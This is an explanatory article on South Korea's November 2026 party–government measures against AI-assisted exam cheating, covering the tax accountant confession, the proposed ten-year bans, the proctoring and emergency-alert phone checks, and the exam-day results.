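# The South Korean government and ruling party's meeting on AI exam cheating, 18 November 2026

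## The exam, the cheating case and the week before the meeting

On 18 November 2026, the day before South Korea's college entrance exam, the government and the ruling Democratic Party met at the National Assembly and agreed on measures against cheating with artificial intelligence. Ministries could order some of these immediately, such as extra supervision in exam rooms. Others, including a ten-year exam ban and a duty for AI companies to hand over records of users asking for exam answers, required new laws. The party wanted the ban to cover the next day's exam even though no law for it existed yet.

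Son (2026), in *Last-minute crackdown on AI cheating tests ruling bloc*, called the measures improvised. The ruling bloc (President Lee Jae Myung's government and the Democratic Party) had put most of them together in three days, after the top scorer in a different state exam confessed to using AI.

### The Suneung

South Koreans call their college entrance exam the Suneung. Its official English name is the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). It takes place once a year, in November, and universities use the scores to choose students. Officials number each exam by the academic year that follows it, so they call the exam of 19 November 2026 the 2027 Suneung.

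Hundreds of thousands of people sit the exam. They include pupils in their last year of high school and repeaters, who retake it to get a better result. Some repeaters have already enrolled at a university and hope to move to a more sought-after one, which is why the ruling bloc's proposals came to include expulsion from university. Some candidates never finished school and hold an equivalency certificate instead. A former university admissions officer put their number at about 22,000 at a hearing on 23 November, which 김 (2026) covered for the news site inews24 in *12년 공부하고 잠재적 범죄자*. Another speaker at the hearing had sat the exam five times.

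The Ministry of Education is responsible for the exam. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation, a state-funded body, sets and marks it, and the metropolitan and provincial education offices manage the test sites. In 2026 there were 1,312 sites and about 75,000 proctors, who supervise the exam rooms, according to The Korea Times' *PM announces package of measures to prevent cheating on college entrance exam* (2026). Any late change to the rules had to reach all of these proctors, an average of nearly 60 per site.

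Many candidates have spent much of their lives preparing for this one day, according to The Straits Times' *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026), and anyone who does badly must wait a year to try again. Under the Higher Education Act, a candidate caught cheating loses that year's result and is barred from the following year's exam, so someone caught in November 2026 could next sit it in November 2028. The rules already barred every electronic device from the exam room, including phones, smartwatches, smart glasses and wireless earphones, according to *靑, 국가자격시험 AI 부정행위 전수조사…수능 감독체계 강화* (이, 2026). Wearing smart glasses during the exam counted as cheating in itself.

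### Party-government consultations and the path of a bill

The meeting of 18 November was a party-government consultation, in Korean *dangjeong*, a word that joins "party" and "government". At such a meeting ministers and leaders of the ruling party settle a common policy. The high-level form brings in the prime minister and the party leader. For 18 November, 박 (2026), in *당정, '수능 AI 부정행위' 대책 협의회…입법 과제 등 논의*, listed five expected participants:

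- Kim Min-seok, leader of the Democratic Party
- Han Byung-do, the party's floor leader in the National Assembly
- Han Seong-sook, the Prime Minister
- Choi Kyo-jin, the Education Minister
- Choi In-ho, the president's senior secretary for political affairs

Kim Min-seok told the meeting that he and the government had called it urgently to review the preparations again, 한 (2026) reported in *수능 D-1, 'AI 부정행위' 대응 총력전 …고위당정 추가 개최*.

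At a consultation, the government and the ruling party make commitments to each other but cannot make law. Ministers then know that the party will defend their orders, and the party's lawmakers know which bills they are to introduce and support. Students, universities and companies have no new obligations until a ministry issues an order under an existing law or the National Assembly passes a new one.

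A bill goes first to the standing committee for its subject, which for exams is the education committee. If that committee approves it, the legislation and judiciary committee checks its wording and its fit with the constitution and other laws. The whole Assembly then votes in plenary session, and the president promulgates the bill if it passes. The education committee passed the bill for the ten-year ban on 2 December, two weeks after the consultation, but it still had to go through the second committee and the plenary vote, according to The Korea Herald's *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing 10-yr ban for cheating* (2026). The education committee's chair, Kim Hee-jung, belongs to the People Power Party, the main conservative opposition party, so the ruling bloc did not have sole control of even the first stage.

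### The tax accountant case

The case that raised the alarm involved the 63rd national tax accountant exam, not the Suneung. The Human Resources Development Service of Korea, which runs the state's vocational and professional qualification exams, held it in two stages, in April and July 2026. The agency handles certificates for about 740,000 people a year and already had a poor record, including shredded answer sheets and leaked exam materials, according to 서울신문's *연 74만명 자격증 관장하는데… 못 미더운 ‘사고 백화점’ 산인공* (2026).

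The top scorer, Han Won-seok, answered 159 of 160 first-stage questions correctly. He scored 100 out of 100 in introductory tax law, where candidates averaged 30.18. In the second stage, which consists of essay papers, he scored 663 of 800 points, an average of about 83. An average of 49.75 was enough to pass. 김 (2026) gave the averages in *'AI 부정행위' 세무사 수석, 경찰 출석⋯허리 숙이며 "수험생들 죄송"*.

He posted these results himself in an online community for tax accountants and said he had passed by studying alone. Tax accountants and tax lawyers argued that the first-stage score was close to impossible, and many people suspected he had used AI glasses, which look much like ordinary glasses but connect the wearer to an AI model. He denied cheating at first.

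이 (2026) reported in *세무사 수석, AI 이용 부정행위 자수⋯감독관 앞에서도 사용했다* that the exam agency still maintained on 13 November that neither the running of the exam nor the marking data showed anything unusual. He sat in the middle of the second row for the first stage and in the middle of the front row for the second. Each room had two proctors, and none of the four noticed any suspicious behaviour.

On Sunday 15 November, four days before the Suneung, the top scorer in the tax accountant exam confessed in a video on the YouTube channel of his lawyer, Lee Don-ho. He said he had used a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI in both stages of that exam, and had cheated the same way in the first stage of the certified public accountant exam. Jung (2026) reported in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* that he would not describe the method further because he did not want others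 to copy it. He said he cheated because his business was failing, he did not know how many years the exam might take him, and he wanted to make his parents proud.

He had already sent the Seoul police a written confession, and they opened a formal investigation the same day. The exam agency apologised, announced a criminal complaint for obstruction of business and began cancelling his pass. The Tax Accountant Act also provides for a five-year exam ban, compared with one year for cheating in the Suneung. Within a day the Democratic Party's leader called for longer bans.

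Jung raised the question that worried officials most, which was whether anyone would have found out if the candidate had scored less conspicuously or kept quiet. The candidate was exposed because he published his marks and people online became suspicious. Neither the supervision nor the agency's own checks had caught him.

The government responded by opening an inquiry into exams held in 2026 for 528 categories of national qualification, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026). That number appears to combine the 491 national technical qualifications that 양 (2026) counted in *정부, 국가자격시험 전수조사 착수…세무사시험 부정행위 여파 확산* with the 37 professional exams that 한 and 옥 (2026) counted in *AI 커닝에 흔들린 국가자격시험…평가 방식도 바꿔야 하나*. Only 15 of the 37 professional exams include a face-to-face interview or a practical test. In the other 22, no examiner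 meets the candidates to check that they have the knowledge their written answers show.

The Labour Ministry and the agency planned to search the year's exams for patterns like those in the tax accountant case (장, 2026, *세무사 'AI 부정행위'에 올해 모든 국가자격시험 조사*). Such a search is best at finding other extreme scores. It would probably miss a candidate who used AI to barely pass, and a high score alone does not prove that a candidate cheated. The ministry and the agency also promised a centre for tip-offs, radio-wave detectors and a full prevention plan by the end of the year.

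### Warnings earlier in 2026

In May, supervisors caught three candidates wearing AI glasses in certification exams for electrical and fire protection engineers, and they later caught two more people using them in an English language test, according to Jung (2026), in *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble*. By the beginning of August, the Education Ministry had told the metropolitan and provincial education offices to prohibit AI glasses in exam rooms and watch candidates closely for suspicious behaviour. Ganglani (2026), citing Reuters in *South Korea faces an AI cheating scandal*, wrote that smart devices were added to the list of banned items in July.

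The instruction relied heavily on what a proctor could see, and the glasses were getting harder to tell from ordinary ones. On 22 July Samsung unveiled a light pair with slim frames and no display. One medical college had told its supervisors in 2025 to look for unusually thick frames, but that advice was of little use against the new model. In August several leading universities, including Seoul National University and Korea University, still had no rules of their own on AI glasses.

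Preparation for the Suneung went further. On 11 November the Seoul Metropolitan Office of Education trained the staff who would look for smart glasses on exam day. The qualification agency had metal detectors ready and had briefed its proctors on new devices. These measures were aimed mainly at smart glasses, but the man who confessed four days after the training had used a different kind of device. The Prime Minister acknowledged this on 16 November, when she told officials to prepare for very small electronic devices and outside helpers as well as AI glasses, according to The Korea Times' *PM vows to mobilize all national capabilities to prevent AI cheating* (2026).

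### Chronology, 15 to 18 November

- 15 November, morning: The top scorer confesses on YouTube, and the Seoul police announce an investigation.
- 15 November, 15:30: Ha Joon-kyung, the president's policy chief, chairs an emergency meeting at the presidential office, which decides on a review of all state qualification exams.
- 15 November, 16:30: Vice Labour Minister Kwon Chang-jun chairs a follow-up meeting with the exam agency.
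- 16 November: Prime Minister Han Seong-sook holds an interagency meeting and announces an emergency response team for the Suneung.
- 16 November: Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin tells a committee meeting that the ministry will inspect every pair of glasses that candidates wear.
- 16 November: Kim Min-seok raises the idea of exam bans of up to ten years, as 김 (2026), in *與 “부정행위 응시제한 10년”… 野 “뒷북 행정… 수능 연기 검토해야”*, reported.
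- 16 November: Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the People Power Party, calls the government's measures inadequate and argues for postponing the Suneung.
- 17 November, 09:17: The top scorer arrives for police questioning as a suspect.
- 17 November: Han Seong-sook chairs a cabinet meeting and announces a package of extra proctors, phone alerts and device checks.
- 17 November: Kim Min-seok tells his party's lawmakers that they will speed up a law for a ten-year ban, starting with this year's Suneung.
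- 17 November: The presidential office has an emergency task force at work, according to 조 (2026), in *정부, '수능 대책' 발표에 與 "관리·감독 철저"…野 "그동안 뭐했나"*.
- 18 November, morning: The government and the Democratic Party hold their consultation at the National Assembly.

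## What the government and the ruling party agreed on 18 November

Yonhap, the national news agency, gave notice of the consultation at 05:01 on the morning it took place. News sites began publishing the opening remarks at 10:05, and by 11:59 inews24 had published an account of the press briefing that followed. The Democratic Party held no separate public leadership meeting that day and made the consultation its main message, 한 reported.

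Kim Min-seok, Han Seong-sook and Choi Kyo-jin attended as planned, as did Lim Ki-keun, head of the Office for Government Policy Coordination. His office works under the Prime Minister and coordinates the ministries. The measures needed the police and the science, interior and education ministries, and officials from all four had joined the Prime Minister when she announced her package the day before.

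At the press briefing, Park Sung-joon, the party's senior spokesperson, presented the joint conclusions, and Lim explained the plans for AI companies. Lee Hye-sook, who runs the Education Ministry's office for higher and lifelong education, took the questions about the constitution, universities and the liability of proctors.

### Opening statements

Han Seong-sook promised to carry out the device checks thoroughly, hold cheats criminally responsible and keep investigating after the exam. According to inews24's report on the opening remarks, she then asked the party to change the law to raise the exam ban to as much as ten years, and to "actively consider" applying the change to acts committed before it was passed.

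She also conceded that the public doubted whether measures adopted so close to the exam could work, and worried that they would only make candidates more anxious. She promised careful supervision so that this anxiety would not lower anyone's marks. The government also planned to send emergency text alerts to phones across the country to expose any that candidates had kept. 김 (2026), in *수능 당일 오전 8시30분 전국에 재난문자 1차 발송…한 총리 “불가피한 조치*, reported that Han called the alerts unavoidable and asked the public to put up with them.

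Kim Min-seok replied that the party would change the law and apply it from this year's exam. He listed penalties of a ban of up to ten years, the cancellation of university places and criminal punishment, including for cheating discovered after the exam. He also promised action against people who invented or spread false information about it.

Kim's answer went further than Han's request. She had asked the party to consider retroactive application, and he promised it.

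### What each side asked of the other

Park said the ruling party had asked the government for thorough checks before the exam, stronger supervision in the exam rooms and zero tolerance of cheating. The government replied that it would check every candidate for smart glasses and miniature cameras, have candidates leave their bags in the corridors and send about 8,400 extra proctors.

Han's 17 November package already included all of this, and Kim had already promised his lawmakers the legal changes she now requested. 배 (2026) accordingly wrote in *당정 “수능서 AI커닝 시 형사 처벌, 입학 취소, 응시제한 10년* that the two sides had "reaffirmed" the ten-year ban. For these items, the meeting mainly turned the two sides' separate promises into a common position.

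The new proposals came from President Lee Jae Myung, who had called for a law requiring AI companies to hand over records of users asking for exam answers (the disclosure duty), and for a reward of at least 100 million won, about $75,000, for informants. At the consultation, the government and the party took up both proposals. They also planned a government task force and a party special committee on exam cheating.

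Reports disagreed on how firmly the ruling bloc had committed to the disclosure duty. Han wrote that the two sides had decided to put it into law, while Son wrote that they were considering bills. Lim had said they agreed to "actively consider and pursue" legislation, and each reporter stressed a different half of the phrase. Park and Lim also said four large technology companies were willing to cooperate, but declined to name them.

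The length of the exam ban was also unclear. Han and Kim both spoke of a ban of up to ten years, which would allow shorter ones. Park told reporters that the ban would increase from one year to ten and did not mention a range.

### Kim's pledges and the Prime Minister's package

The ten-year figure appears to have started with the party. On the morning of 16 November, Kim told a party leadership meeting that he would immediately look at tougher penalties for exam cheating in general. *김민석 “시험 부정행위, 응시 제한 5~10년으로 강화 검토* (이 and 정, 2026) interprets this as bans of five to ten years. His words could also mean an increase from five years, which already applied to the tax accountant exam, to ten.

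He was more specific on 17 November, when he promised the party's lawmakers the ten-year ban. 이 (2026), in *여당, AI 부정행위 특별법 제정 착수 "수능 10년 제한 올해부터 적용*, listed his other pledges:

- a special act against AI cheating
- cancelled admissions and criminal punishment for cheating found after the exam
- at least one person at each test site assigned to AI cheating
- protection for proctors from excessive blame when they act on a suspicion
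- severe punishment for spreading false information about the exam

Pressian, a news site, reported the pledge of a ten-year ban at 13:51. An hour earlier, 조 had reported the Prime Minister's instructions to that morning's cabinet meeting. The instructions included voiding results, disqualification and criminal complaints, but not a ten-year ban.

Han did include the ban in her address to the nation that afternoon. 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *韓총리 "수능 감독 인력 8400여명 추가 배치⋯스마트안경·소지품 전수검사"(종합)* that she would consult the National Assembly at once so that the tougher penalty could cover this year's exam. She also announced that repeaters already enrolled at a university would be expelled for cheating. The government had agreed with the Korean Council for University Education, the universities' association, to keep cheats out of universities for ten years.

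Her package also matched Kim's pledge on staffing, assigning about 1,800 people to deal with smart devices, enough for at least one at each test site. It included a promise from global technology companies to help if investigators suspected that someone had photographed an exam paper and asked an AI model for the answers.

### The President's instructions and their dates

Lee Jae Myung, who was in Manila for a summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, held an emergency meeting on the Suneung by video. The Prime Minister, the education, science and interior ministers and Lee's chief of staff took part, according to inews24. Han and Choi therefore had their orders directly from Lee before they met Kim the next morning.

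The President told them to make sure the Prime Minister's package worked in practice and to close any gaps at once. He argued that cheating with electronic devices leaves data, so investigators could detect it afterwards, and that telling the public this would deter people. He also ordered a search for every case in which someone photographed a paper during the exam and uploaded it to an AI service, 김 (2026) reported in *李대통령 "수능 중 문제지 촬영해 AI에 올린 사례 전수조사"…신고 포상 1억 검토*.

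An investigation of that kind depends on records that AI companies hold. In the afternoon the Prime Minister had spoken of voluntary cooperation, but by the evening the President wanted a legal obligation. 서울신문's *李대통령 “수능 부정 신고 1억 이상 포상 검토”…빅테크 자료 제출 의무화 추진* (2026) reported the President's proposal along with his orders on the reward and additional emergency alerts. 한 traced the proposed disclosure duty to a social media post by the President. He may have raised it both there and in the video meeting, since he also announced the reward on X after the meeting.

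The President gave these instructions on 17 November, though some reports date them to the 18th. inews24 covered the video meeting at 21:22 on the 17th, and 서울신문 reported the orders on the reward and the disclosure duty at 21:43. Manila is one hour behind Seoul, so the meeting fell on the same date in both cities. The Korea Times' *Lee calls exam cheating 'grave crime,' proposes 100 million won reward* (2026), first published at 23:08, also placed the meeting on Tuesday the 17th and said the post on X came after it. In its coverage of the briefing on the 18th, inews24 described the President's instructions as given "the day before".

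The confusion probably has two causes. Some outlets published the story only the next morning, though one such article, *이 대통령, 수능 부정행위 신고자에 ‘1억원’ 이상 포상 검토 지시* (지, 2026), gave the right date. The President also posted on X again on the 18th, by then from China, where he was attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *반드시 그 책임을 묻겠다”…수능 하루 전 이 대통령이 SNS에 올린 글* (김, 2026) quoted this second post, in which he wished the candidates well and promised to pursue cheats after the exam. On the evening of the 17th, he had already given the orders that shaped the consultation.

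### The measures sorted

The table labels measures that need a new law "legislative" and those that ministries can order under existing law "administrative". It also shows whether each measure was new on 18 November or already public, and how strong the commitment is. In Korean official language, to "pursue" a measure (*chujin*) means to work towards it as a chosen goal, while to "actively consider" it (*jeokgeuk geomto*) means it may still be dropped.

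| Measure | Legislative or administrative | New on 18 November? | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,400 extra proctors | Administrative | No: Prime Minister's package, 17 November | Firm: "will" |
| Checks for smart glasses and miniature cameras | Administrative | No: same package | Firm: "will" |
| Bags left in the corridor | Administrative | No: same package | Firm: "will" |
| Metal detectors | Administrative | No: same package | Firm; for use on suspicion |
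| Limits on public Wi-Fi near test sites | Administrative | No: same package | Firm |
| Emergency text alerts | Administrative | No: same package; the President ordered more alerts that evening | Firm: "will" |
| Help from AI companies and telecom operators in investigations | Administrative; voluntary for AI companies | No: same package | Four companies willing to cooperate, according to Park |
| Criminal complaints against cheats who use devices | Administrative, under existing criminal law | No: same package | Firm: "will" |
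| Insurance and legal support for proctors | Administrative; a formal exemption from liability may need a law | No: the ministry promised support on 17 November | Firm on insurance and legal support |
| Ten-year ban | Legislative | No: Kim and the Prime Minister, 17 November | "Agreed" to pursue a change in the law |
| Retroactive application of the ban | Legislative | No: Kim and the Prime Minister, 17 November | Kim: "will apply"; Prime Minister: asked the party to "actively consider" |
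| Cancelled admission for cheating found later | Legislative, for the legal basis Kim promised | No: Kim and the Prime Minister, 17 November | Kim: "will" create a legal basis |
| Expulsion and limits on readmission | Legislative; universities can already discipline students under their own rules | Partly: expulsion dates from 17 November, the plan for a law from the 18th | "Will pursue" |
| Disclosure duty | Legislative | Yes as joint policy; the President ordered it on 17 November | "Will actively consider and pursue" |
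| Reward for informants | Administrative, once the government has written payment rules | Yes as joint policy; the President ordered it on 17 November | "Will actively consider" |
| Longer exam time if alerts cause delays | Administrative | Yes | Under review |
| Action against false information about the exam | Not specified | No: Kim and the Prime Minister, 17 November | "Will respond strictly" |
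| Government task force on exam cheating | Administrative | Yes | Firm: to start after the exam |
| Party special committee on AI cheating | Neither: an internal party body | Yes | Firm: "will" set up |

Park told reporters that the ruling bloc would actively consider the reward, but the Prime Minister's office said in a release the same day that the government would pursue it, write the necessary rules quickly and start paying it with this year's exam. The office also said that the task force, led by the Prime Minister, would begin full operation on 20 November.

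### Orders for the next morning and bills for later

The exam was on 19 November, less than a day after the consultation. Ministries had time to instruct proctors and send text alerts, but the National Assembly could not pass a bill that quickly, so only the administrative measures could apply to the exam.

Han Jeong-ae, the party's secretary-general, and other lawmakers introduced its bills on 18 November, after the consultation had begun. Newspim, a news agency, reported this at 20:30, twelve hours before the first emergency alert was due. On 24 November, five days after the exam, the party's floor leader was still setting out a timetable for the ban. According to inews24, he planned for it to be introduced in the education committee on 27 November and reviewed by a subcommittee on 30 November.

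Anyone who cheated on 19 November was therefore subject to the old law and its one-year ban. Prosecutors could also charge a candidate with obstructing official duties by deception, which was already an offence on exam day and carries up to five years in prison.

No law yet provided for the ten-year ban, so that morning it could only work as a warning. The President had told officials to publicise it, together with the loss of university places, so that people would know the punishment was on a different scale from before. The Korea Times reported the government as warning that cheats "will be banned" for ten years. A candidate who believed this might have left a device at home. But to punish someone who ignored the warning, the Assembly would have to pass the ban afterwards and backdate it to 19 November, which is why the ruling bloc paired the ban with retroactive application. On 20 November,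 the day after the exam, the Education Ministry was still promising to work with the Assembly on a legal basis, according to inews24's report on the first task force meeting.

The disclosure duty had a similar gap, but delay mattered less because investigators would need the records only after the exam. Until a law existed, they could ask the four companies for help or use their existing powers in criminal cases. The reward could also wait, since informants could come forward later. A decision on longer exam time was needed before the exam, because if an alert interrupted a test, the people running the site would have to know immediately whether to give candidates the lost minutes back. On the eve of the exam, Lee Hye-sook could say only that the ministry was reviewing the question.

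## Extra proctors, phone alerts and device checks in the exam rooms

To catch cheats on exam day, the government relied on the Prime Minister's 17 November package of extra staff, physical checks, phone alerts and radio signal detection.

### Staff at the test sites

Of the roughly 8,400 extra staff, 6,600 were to watch the corridors and 1,800 were to specialise in smart devices, according to The Korea Times. An even spread over the 1,312 sites gives these averages:

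| Group | Total | Average per site |
|---|---|---|
| Proctors | about 75,000 | 57 |
| Extra hallway proctors | about 6,600 | 5 |
| Device specialists | about 1,800 | 1.4 |

The exam had 551,864 candidates in 21,009 rooms, inews24 reported on the day. An average site therefore had 16 rooms, with about 26 candidates in each. That works out to about one extra hallway proctor for every three rooms, and one device specialist for every 12 rooms, or about 300 candidates.

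A specialist could investigate a suspicious case but could not inspect everyone before the first session. Ordinary proctors, many of them schoolteachers, had to do the first check, and they had less than two days to learn the full package of measures.

### Checks before the first session

Han advised candidates to leave every electronic device at home. Anyone who brought one had to switch it off and give it to a proctor before the first session began. After that, having a device counted as cheating, even if the candidate had not used it.

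This rule made enforcement much simpler because a proctor who found a phone did not have to show what its owner had done with it. It also meant that forgetful candidates, as well as dishonest ones, could lose a year's result. 박 (2026) reported in *수능날 ‘위급 재난문자’ 최소 2차례 보낸다…시험 중에도 불시 발송* that the rule also covered phones left in bags, and that the government planned to stop candidates who left them there from continuing the exam.

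The physical checks dealt with places where someone might hide a camera or a receiver:

- **Glasses:** Candidates put their glasses on the desk before the first session so that proctors could check them.
- **Clothing:** Candidates covered their buttons with stickers, in case one concealed a camera. Proctors also had orders to look at collars.
- **Pens:** The Education Ministry banned candidates' own writing instruments and handed out pens at every site.
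- **Bags:** Candidates left their bags in the corridor, where the hallway proctors listened and watched for phones.
- **Metal detectors:** Proctors had these for use on suspicion. One candidate said that staff had also used them to check medicines.

At half a minute per candidate, one proctor would need 13 minutes to check the glasses and clothing of a full room. Half a minute was probably too short to recognise smart glasses. In October, before the tax accountant case became public, 82% of middle and high school teachers in a survey said AI glasses were hard to identify, according to *교사 82% “수능 AI 안경 식별 불가”...민원·분쟁 공포 호소* (이, 2026).

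The government also arranged to block Wi-Fi inside the test sites and public Wi-Fi networks near them. This cuts off devices that rely only on those networks, but phones can still use the mobile network, so the government needed a separate way to find them.

### How the emergency alert finds a hidden phone

South Korea's government can send emergency texts to every mobile phone in the country. It normally uses them for disasters. The highest grade of alert has two properties that make it useful in an exam room: the owner of the phone cannot refuse it, and it sounds even when the phone is muted. The method works as follows:

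1. Before the first session, candidates switch off their phones and hand them in. Staff make sure that no proctor's phone will ring.
2. The government sends the alert to the whole country.
3. Every phone that is switched on sounds an alarm at full volume, at least 40 decibels, for 10.5 seconds.
4. Since all the permitted phones are off or out of the way, a phone that rings in a room or a corridor is probably one that a candidate kept.
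5. A proctor follows the sound to a person or a bag and confiscates the phone.

Forty decibels is about as loud as a quiet library. A phone ringing near that minimum would be easy to hear in a silent exam room, but perhaps not through a bag and a coat in a corridor, so the hallway proctors had to be near the bags when the alert went out.

The alert does not detect phones that are switched off or equipment without its own mobile connection, such as most small cameras and earphones. In the tax accountant case, however, the candidate used a smartphone with his camera, and an alert could have exposed the phone even if nobody noticed the camera.

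Han had said in the address that the alert would come before the exam started, so a candidate could also avoid a single alert by keeping a phone off until it had passed. The additional alerts that President Lee Jae Myung ordered addressed this gap. On the 18th the ministries announced one alert at 08:30 and at least one more at an undisclosed time, which could reveal a phone that a candidate switched on later in the day.

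Everyone else in the country, including foreign residents, also received the alerts. 박 reported that the government planned to warn people through television captions, electronic signs and ordinary text messages, and asked drivers and passengers on public transport not to be startled. The later alerts told people to carry on with their day.

### Why officials considered extra time

An alarm during a test interrupts everyone in the room. The proctor has to find the phone, confirm whose it is and take the candidate out. A user on X asked the President about this, and he replied that he had already told officials to look at extending the test by the time lost.

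Lee thought this would take two or three minutes unless a room had several cheats, Hankyoreh reported. The newspaper also found two precedents. During the November 2023 exam, a power cut at a high school in Jeju forced candidates to move to spare rooms, and they received five extra minutes. In November 2025, a school in Cheongju added four minutes after trouble with the broadcast for the English listening test.

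In both cases, staff at a single school dealt with a local fault. A national alert could interrupt any of the 21,009 rooms, each for a different length of time, and proctors would have to measure the delay themselves. Extra minutes would also not help a candidate who lost concentration because of the noise.

The government said publicly that the alerts would not interfere with the running of the exam. That was hard to reconcile with the President's order to prepare for lost time. The claim was most plausible for alerts sent before a test or between two tests, which is when the ministries sent two of the three.

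### What signal detection can and cannot find

Device specialists also scanned for radio signals, such as Wi-Fi from phones and Bluetooth from earphones. A signal gets stronger as the scanner gets closer to the device, so a proctor can use it to narrow down where the device is. On exam day, staff followed a strong Wi-Fi signal to a bag in a corridor.

A scanner by itself can show that a nearby device is transmitting, but not who owns it or what the owner is doing with it. The signal may come from a phone forgotten in a bag, school equipment or someone outside the building. Blocking the ordinary Wi-Fi networks probably also helped, because it left fewer signals unrelated to cheating to sort through.

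Some AI models, known as on-device AI, can run on a phone or another small device without contacting a server. At the People Power Party's hearing on 23 November, a 24-year-old university student argued that such a device could work without giving off any wireless signal, so radio detectors would not find it.

김 reported a partial answer from Kim Yong-dae, a professor of electrical engineering at KAIST, a leading science and technology university. If the AI runs offline on a phone or tablet but the camera and earphone are separate, the devices may still need to connect to each other wirelessly, and detectors could pick up that connection. Kim Yong-dae had earlier suggested equipment that analyses radio frequencies, with directional antennas to show where a transmission comes from.

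The two men were talking about different equipment, and each was right about his own. On-device AI works without an internet connection, but a cheat's devices may still send signals to each other. A self-contained device would send no such signals, so a proctor would have to find it by searching. Kim Hee-jung, the education committee's chair, said at the hearing that blocking networks stops some methods, while others can be stopped only by keeping the device out of the room.

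On-device AI also limits what investigators can do afterwards, because an AI company has no record of a question that was never sent to it. A search of company records, which the ruling bloc wanted to make compulsory, would therefore miss the same candidates as a scanner that looks for internet traffic.

### Objections from teachers, candidates and parents

*Blame game erupts over last-minute Suneung checks* (Lee and Park, 2026), published by The Korea Herald on the afternoon of 18 November, describes teachers who did not know how they would carry out the new checks. It also describes candidates who worried both that others would cheat and that proctors would wrongly suspect them. A 51-year-old parent said her daughter had become very anxious after hearing that shops had sold thousands of miniature cameras. The girl had asked whether her grades would fall because other people cheated.

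Teachers complained on 17 November that they had more to check but no extra time, because the exam timetable had not changed, Newspim reported. In one survey after the exam, more than 87% of proctors said they had not had enough time to prepare, and 98% had supervised at least three sessions, according to 이데일리's *화장실도 못 가”…수능감독 교사 98% “3교시 이상 감독* (2026).

The Gyeonggi branch of the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union surveyed 332 teachers who had worked at test sites in the province. *경기 수능 감독교사 93.4% “극심한 부담·혼란”* (이, 2026) reports that 93.4% of them described severe strain and confusion. A union survey is likely to attract teachers with a grievance, and 332 people are a small share of the province's exam staff. But the ministries were still announcing details of the alerts the day before the exam, which also supports the complaint about preparation.

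The government meant the 8,400 extra staff to handle the added work. It had also discussed postponing the exam but decided against it because the papers were already on their way to the test sites and a delay would disrupt university admissions, according to the news agency News1. Jung (2026) reported in *Education minister resigns amid backlash over CSAT anti-cheating measures* that Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin accepted responsibility for the confusion when he offered to resign on 22 November.

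**Fear of false accusations.** One high school senior worried that his horn-rimmed glasses would look suspicious, according to Park (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears*. At the hearing on 23 November, the head of an alternative school said she had heard of pupils who wore short sleeves to the November exam so that nobody would suspect them. A candidate who had taken the exam five times said people were afraid that others would report them if their scores went up. He had heard rumours about AI cheating devices but had never seen one.

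Han had promised at the consultation that careful supervision would keep this anxiety from lowering anyone's marks. The promise concerned how proctors would behave and included no procedure for candidates to challenge a mistaken suspicion during the exam, when a long argument could disrupt them more than the check itself.

Candidates and parents feared that alarms and searches would distract people who had done nothing wrong. Officials promised to silence proctors' phones, said normal testing would continue and raised the possibility of extra time. Some critics doubted that the measures would achieve much. The five-time candidate told the hearing that newer cheating methods could get past the additional checks of sleeves and medicines.

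**Proctors' liability.** A proctor could get into trouble for acting on a suspicion or for ignoring one. 서울신문 described earlier disputes between parents and proctors. In one, a proctor caught a candidate marking answers after time was up, and the candidate's parent responded with verbal abuse and a one-person protest. Other families went to court over a phone that was found, or over a proctor's comment on how a candidate had filled in an entry. Smart glasses made such disputes more likely, because an honest candidate may be wearing ordinary glasses that look similar.

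Insight reported on 18 November that the teachers' union in Incheon had asked the government to supply specialist detection equipment instead of making proctors responsible for recognising AI devices. The union was reacting to Choi's admission that he did not expect to be able to catch this kind of cheating.

Choi had told the education committee on 16 November that the ministry would protect proctors who faced complaints or lawsuits over their checks. Besides legal support, proctors had liability insurance worth 200 million won (about $150,000), which covered about 100,000 people, according to 이데일리's *일반 안경인데 왜 잡아" 소송 우려…수능 감독관들 '2억 보험' 들었다* (2026). The insurance presumably also covered others who worked at the sites, since there were only 83,400 proctors and extra staff.

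Insurance pays damages and legal support helps with a defence, but neither stops a parent from suing. Insurance for individual proctors also does not settle whether honest candidates could claim compensation from the state if proctors failed to stop cheating, a question Financial News raised on the morning of the exam.

### The results of exam day

The first alert went out at 08:30. By 10:00, staff had reported 22 phones in nine of the country's provinces and large cities. Vice Education Minister Choi Eun-ok said at 11:00 that the searches had not delayed the start of the test anywhere, and that nobody had yet reported a device more advanced than a smartphone. After the first session, staff handed the 22 candidates over to the exam offices at their sites, where officials checked them for cameras and similar equipment. Waiting until the session ended spared the other candidates the interruption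 for which the President had wanted to compensate them.

The second alert followed at 14:21, immediately after the third session. 김 (2026), in *[속보] 교육부 '2차 위급 재난문자, 오후 2시 21분 발송… 3교시 종료 직후'*, published the time at 13:08, more than an hour beforehand, so people outside the exam rooms could know when to expect it. The third alert came at 14:57. On the exam's usual timetable the fourth session starts at 14:50, which would make this the only alert that sounded during a test.

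The ministry announced a provisional total of 98 device cases that evening and raised it to 111 the next day, after reports from the fifth and last session. 김, 조 and 한 (2026), in *수능 전자기기 부정행위 111건…106건 시험 무효·5건 형사처벌 촉각*, gave the breakdown:

| How the case came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| First alert, 08:30 | 31 |
| Second alert, 14:21 | 11 |
| Third alert, 14:57 | 12 |
| Other checks, including searches and Wi-Fi detection | 52 |
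| Suspected use of a device to cheat | 5 |
| Total | 111 |

The President's additional alerts exposed 23 phones that the first had not, more than two-fifths of all the phones that the alerts found. Some owners had probably switched their phones on during the day, and staff may have failed to hear other phones at 08:30. Ordinary supervision uncovered almost as many cases as the alerts did. Proctors caught candidates using phones at lunchtime, carrying earphones in their pockets or taking them to the toilet.

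The five cases of suspected use were:

- a candidate in South Chungcheong Province with smart glasses
- a candidate in Gyeonggi Province with a small camera and wireless earphones
- a candidate in Seoul who photographed exam questions with a phone
- two candidates, one in Seoul and one in Gyeonggi, who used phones in the toilet

Only two of the five cases involved the kind of equipment that had caused the alarm. The ministry treated all five as possible attempts to cheat with a device, which does not prove that anyone obtained answers from an AI model. Officials were still examining devices, so not all of the other 106 cases had been confirmed as simple possession.

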